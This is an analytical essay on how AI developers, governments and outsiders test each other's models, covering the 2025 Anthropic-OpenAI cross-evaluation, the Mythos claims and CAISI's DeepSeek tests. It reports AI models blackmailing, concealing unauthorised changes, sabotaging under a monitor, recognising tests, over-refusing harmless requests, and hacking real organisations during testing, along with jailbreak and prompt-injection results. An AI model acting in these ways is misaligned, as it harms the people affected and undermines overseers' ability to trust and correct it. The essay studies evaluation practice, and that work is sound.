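Most people who find a fault in an AI model have no agreement with its developer. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that some risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because a developer's terms of use may forbid the kinds of requests that safety tests require. They asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith research and to let an independent body decide who qualifies.

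A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, modelled partly on practice in software security. A report would state which version of the system the finder used, how to reproduce the result and who might be harmed. The group also wanted developers to run disclosure programmes that cover more than security. It wanted a shared centre to pass reports on to other developers, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works against another's.

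AI flaws are harder to fit into such a system than most software bugs. A model may give a dangerous answer only once in 80 attempts, so the developer's engineer could try the prompt ten times and see nothing wrong. The finder therefore needs to report both the number of attempts and how many succeeded. The developer and the finder may also disagree about whether an answer is harmful at all, and the proposed form can record that disagreement but not resolve it. Groups like Project Zero set public deadlines for software makers that dismiss a report. Setting a deadline for an AI developer is a harder choice, because the developer may have to retrain the model to remove the weakness, and publishing the prompt would let anyone use it in the meantime.

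## What happens when AI developers produce safety evidence about each other?

Most people who report a flaw in an AI model uninvited have little computing power and have never built such a system. A competing developer has the computing power and the experience, but it may win customers if the model it tests looks dangerous. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a cross-evaluation, in which competing developers test each other's models.

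### How the exchange worked

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, while its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered directly. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

The testers sent requests to the models through an API, the connection that customers' software uses. Both companies relaxed some filters that would have blocked the test requests, so the results describe the models themselves rather than ChatGPT or the Claude app. The companies exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, say the exchange was meant to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

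For much of its testing, Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4 as the examiner. The examiner invented a setting, played a user and held a conversation with the model under test. In one conversation it posed as a partner in a wealth-management firm, and GPT-4.1 agreed to move a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky funds with high fees. A second copy of Claude then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. Anthropic averaged the scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

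OpenAI (2025) mostly used fixed prompts and automatic graders. It also designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research to tempt a model into breaking a rule and lying about it, and ran each one 100 times. In one scenario, a model could get access to a powerful tool only by promising not to use it, and then found that the tool would give much better results.

| Behaviour | Tester | Result | Reason for caution |
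|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with crimes | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were more careful | The examiner's instructions encouraged the models to comply |
| Flattery, including agreeing with delusions | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree | An AI played the users |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4% of extreme scenarios, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | Claude decided which refusals were needless |
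| Resisting tricks that bypass safeguards | OpenAI | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Grading errors caused most of the gap |
| Obeying the operator over the user | OpenAI | Claude did slightly better than o3 | OpenAI had found the prompts by attacking its own models |
| Inventing facts | OpenAI | Claude declined up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes | The models could not search the web |
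| Breaking rules and lying | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, with little difference between the companies | OpenAI had built most scenarios around its own smaller models |

Bowman and colleagues report in their summary that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. But in their detailed findings, they rate o4-mini, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as worse than Claude on many measures. The result for o3 is better supported, though it also depended on the examiner. When Claude Sonnet 4 took over as examiner and chose its own lines of questioning, o3 was no better than the Claude models at refusing to help with harmful requests.

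### How much is a competitor's praise worth?

Anthropic would probably have preferred to find o3 worse than Claude, so its praise of o3 went against its own interest. Its text-only test system also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because Anthropic had built it for Claude and did not use OpenAI's own tool-use mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then ending their turn without doing so.

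An unfamiliar set-up can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic tested whether models could secretly complete a harmful task while another AI watched them. Claude succeeded much more often than OpenAI's models, which made it look more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their test system, which discarded a model's hidden reasoning between turns. A model that cannot keep track of its plan will do badly at sabotage even if it is willing to try.

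Later research suggests that favouritism may not be the main problem with using Claude as the judge. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored about 450 transcripts. On average, the Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but the OpenAI judge scored them 0.39 points higher and the Google judge 0.35, so the Claude judge's higher scores were not simply favouritism.

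The choice of judge can still change a result. In the same study, OpenAI's judge scored transcripts 0.63 points lower on average than Claude did. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which used AI judges to grade web applications, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with the other AI judges on only 33% to 39% of steps, while two versions of Claude agreed on 88%. Having another Claude model regrade the transcripts would therefore have added little to Anthropic's findings. Regrading a random sample with OpenAI's judge and some human reviewers would have been more useful.

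OpenAI checked many of its own grader's decisions by hand. In one case, a prejudiced landlord asked what to tell prospective tenants, and the grader marked Claude Opus 4 as failing for suggesting lawful ways to screen them. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, and OpenAI concluded that they explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini. This admission is credible because it removed most of the lead OpenAI's own models had seemed to hold.

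Tests that a company develops by attacking its own models can also be biased against those models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 50 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are independent. If one company tests both models on the 50 prompts that defeated its own, its model will fail all 50, while its competitor's will fail about two or three. This bias is the opposite of the one found in drug companies' trials, which tended to favour the sponsor.

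OpenAI's prompts about conflicting instructions came from this kind of search. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Although such tests are a poor way to rank models, they are good for finding new weaknesses, because one company may use a trick that the other has never tried.

OpenAI also had more evidence than Anthropic about why the other company's model behaved as it did. OpenAI could quote reasoning in which Claude Opus 4 planned to explain an unauthorised change without directly admitting to it. Anthropic could not use tests that rely on a model's private reasoning text, so it had to judge o3 by its responses and actions. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons, and for most of these results only the broad findings deserve much weight.

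### What the companies changed

Neither company has named a model change it made because of the other's findings. Anthropic said its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, was significantly better at refusing misuse and moderately better at avoiding flattery. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on the same problems. But GPT-5 came out in early August, only about a month after the testing ended, and OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched work it was already doing.

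The exercise had a clearer effect on the tests themselves. Bowman and colleagues said working with OpenAI's models had shown them many ways to improve their evaluations. OpenAI re-examined some of its own and called for more standard equipment. These lessons were easy to accept because every model was already on sale, so no finding could delay a launch.

The exchange coincided with a commercial dispute. According to Dataconomy, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's API access, alleging that the team had used Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the two matters were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's testers, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Such access is hard to agree on because a competitor can use the same connection to look for faults or to collect answers for training its own model.

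OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second exercise in 2026, which The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported that September. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a binding agreement that would have covered commercial models but not unreleased ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each side would have promised not to keep the other's data.

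News outlets disagreed about what happened next. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described continuing negotiations, and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) noted that nobody had presented the pact as complete. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the pact had collapsed after reaching the contract stage. No results from a second exchange seem to have appeared by late November.

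Anthropic never expected such exchanges to become a large part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising. It preferred to publish its tools so that others could use them without negotiating. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used Anthropic's Petri software to build tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. Publishing tools spreads good methods, but a flaw in a widely used tool could mislead many testers in the same way.

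### One company's disclosure and another's records

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. One model attacked a company that happened to share a name with its fictional target, and took several hundred rows of data. Another uploaded malware to a public library of Python software, and a security company that downloaded it had its credentials stolen.

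Days later, OpenAI reported a very similar case. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Irregular, a firm that tests OpenAI's models, had found that models accidentally given internet access had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. It is unclear whether Anthropic's disclosure led to this discovery.

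Anthropic's search is a better example of a developer acting on a competitor's evidence than anything in the 2025 exercise. The announcement embarrassed OpenAI, so Anthropic had little reason to think OpenAI had invented the incident. Anthropic also didn't need to trust OpenAI's account of the details, because it could search its own logs for the same kind of failure. American nuclear operators circulate incident reports for the same purpose.

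### Checking the claims about Mythos

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the alarm as self-delusion.

Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws because the software's makers had not yet fixed them. For some, it published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text of a hidden report. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. The fingerprint cannot show that the flaw is serious. Contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 reports and given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. The claim about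 thousands of serious flaws was therefore extrapolated from a much smaller number that people had checked.

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, tried to show that Mythos was less unusual than it seemed. It gave eight other models, some small and cheap, the code containing one of Anthropic's best examples of a flaw Mythos had found, and all eight spotted the flaw. But AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code, whereas Mythos had searched whole programs.

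AISLE showed that cheap models could recognise the flaw, but not that they could have found it at a reasonable cost. Suppose a small model flags 90% of flawed pieces of code and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In a program with 10,000 pieces, five of them flawed, it would flag four or five flawed pieces and about 1,000 sound ones.

The makers of the software were better placed to judge. Mozilla said that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla had early access to the model and might have wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic, but it had to decide that each flaw was worth its engineers' time to fix.

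The UK AI Security Institute published the results of its own test of Mythos on 13 April, six days after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking problems. The institute also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

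The test was valuable because the institute had no product to sell and had given other companies' models the same problems. But the simulated network had no defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute said it could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The test also did not check Anthropic's count of unknown flaws, since breaking into a network is a different task from searching a browser's code.

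Later that month the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same network attack in two of ten attempts. Chance could easily explain the difference from Mythos's three. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards. The institute's results therefore supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was dangerous, but weakened the impression that no other model was comparable.

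### American tests of Chinese models

Much of the American government's testing of Chinese models doesn't require the developers' permission. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, can therefore download these models and run them on its own machines.

CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. When its testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work.

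CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. The department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, used CAISI's report on DeepSeek's models to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report also measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. That was reasonable to measure, but including it made it easier for Chinese readers to dismiss the security findings as politics. Anyone who doubts those findings can download the same models and test them, so CAISI's motives matter much less than they would if only CAISI had access.

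Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had reached a milder conclusion in a paper in *Nature*. It rated R1's basic safety as moderate, similar to GPT-4o's, and said that its own filtering system made the model considerably safer. CAISI tested the model without DeepSeek's filters, as someone who downloads it would use it, so both accounts could be accurate for different users. DeepSeek also advised others who offered its models to add comparable controls, partly conceding CAISI's point.

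DeepSeek does not seem to have published a technical reply to CAISI. China's Foreign Ministry had objected to earlier foreign restrictions on DeepSeek as politicising trade and technology, an objection unrelated to the model's behaviour. Some Chinese researchers have tested Chinese and American models themselves. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis of models from both countries and found that none had crossed its "red lines", or thresholds for unacceptable danger.

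In May 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models, a larger gap than DeepSeek's own results suggested. CAISI relied partly on unpublished tests. Keeping those tests secret stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it also means DeepSeek can't repeat them. CAISI's report also found V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on most tests. That finding is more credible than the gap, because it helps a Chinese company and CAISI had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

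### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI incidents, but have published little about how. China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that the two had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that on 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify a starting date, which incidents would count or what each side would share.

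The channel was still a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent also said in a speech that day that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods is easier than exchanging results, because a government can describe a good test without revealing how its own country's models performed.

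Ten days later Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. No written statement from their talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Without a text, neither government can easily show that the other has broken it.

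In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, described some of what a working US-China channel for AI incidents would need. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can only pass on those it knows about. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to share, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country was a likely trigger.

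A government that received such a message would have to decide whether to believe it. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, and Chinese officials think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If Washington calls after they discover the break-in and says it was an accident, they learn almost nothing, because Washington would probably say so either way. They learn much more from a call before they notice. If Washington would give early warning of 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, the call should raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 92%. The channel would therefore be most useful if companies reported incidents to their governments within hours.

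### Can a rival repeat the test?

In other fields, rivals and outsiders have been most persuasive when the recipient could repeat their test. Tests of a downloadable model are easier to repeat because a published copy does not change. Commercial models are soon superseded, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer ones by the time they published their findings. A set of test prompts stays useful longer than a score because the recipient can run it on each new version.

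Testers need many runs to detect rare behaviour. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, o4-mini resorted to blackmail in 1% of runs. If that is the true rate, a tester who ran the scenario 100 times would have a 37% chance of seeing no blackmail, and would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a competitor who repeats the test will probably see the same good behaviour and wrongly take it as confirmation. OpenAI found that both Claude Opus 4 and o3 sometimes remarked in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

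The UK institute examined this problem by asking models to tell its simulated tasks from records of real use, and the models did little better than guessing. This suggests the simulations were realistic, though the institute still thought that models' awareness of testing complicated its results. It could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so it had less chance of noticing when GPT-5 suspected a test.

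### Shared losses, secrets and competition law

Nuclear operators accepted inspections partly because an accident at one plant threatened them all, and few of them competed for customers. AI developers share some of that danger, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. But a smaller embarrassment may just send that company's customers to a competitor. Developers therefore have more reason to cooperate over severe risks than over everyday faults such as flattery.

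Protecting trade secrets can also conflict with keeping evidence. The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed included a promise not to keep data, which would have discouraged each company from training on the other's answers. But if the promise covered transcripts, the testers would also have had to destroy the evidence for their findings. Chemical laboratories must keep their raw data so that inspectors can check a disputed result. A neutral body could hold the transcripts instead, and open them only if the companies disagreed.

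Competition law limits what competitors may agree to do about a finding. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler were allowed to discuss technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, but they used their technical meetings to agree not to clean it better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete in this way. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement.

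Exchanging test results on models already on sale is probably lawful in most cases. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, and information about a flaw in a model's safeguards is similar. Agreeing to delay releases, or to adopt the same limited safeguards, would be much riskier legally. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The companies may need government approval if this work comes to include joint decisions about when to release models.

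### Access in both directions

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly equal access to each other's models, except for reasoning text, but they could test only models that customers could already use. The agreement they discussed in 2026 would have had the same limit. OpenAI could have tested an ordinary Claude model but not one that Anthropic had withheld because it was too dangerous, which is the kind of model competitors have most reason to worry about.

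Access between the United States and China is more lopsided. American testers can download DeepSeek's models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. Chinese researchers who get access in other ways risk losing it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed detailed rules for checking nuclear test yields only after each had measured an explosion on the other's territory. The United States and China have announced no similar arrangement for AI.

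### Who could act as a referee?

Government institutes come closest to refereeing between developers. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. That December, the US institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, comparing it with earlier models from both companies. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release.

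Even neutral testers can disagree about which model performs best. On the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%. A company could therefore have claimed the lead by quoting whichever institute's results favoured it. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* explains that o1 had trouble using tools, so the institutes adapted their software to help it, and that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher.

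Neither institute could stop OpenAI from releasing o1. The European Union has gone further in giving an outside body some power over developers. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice must have independent external evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks and must give them adequate access. Developers are exempt if a similar model has already proved safe or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the code is a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the Act.

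No such body has authority over the American and Chinese governments. Each government can punish its own companies for hiding an incident, but if one withholds a report from the other, the other can only complain, retaliate or leave the talks.
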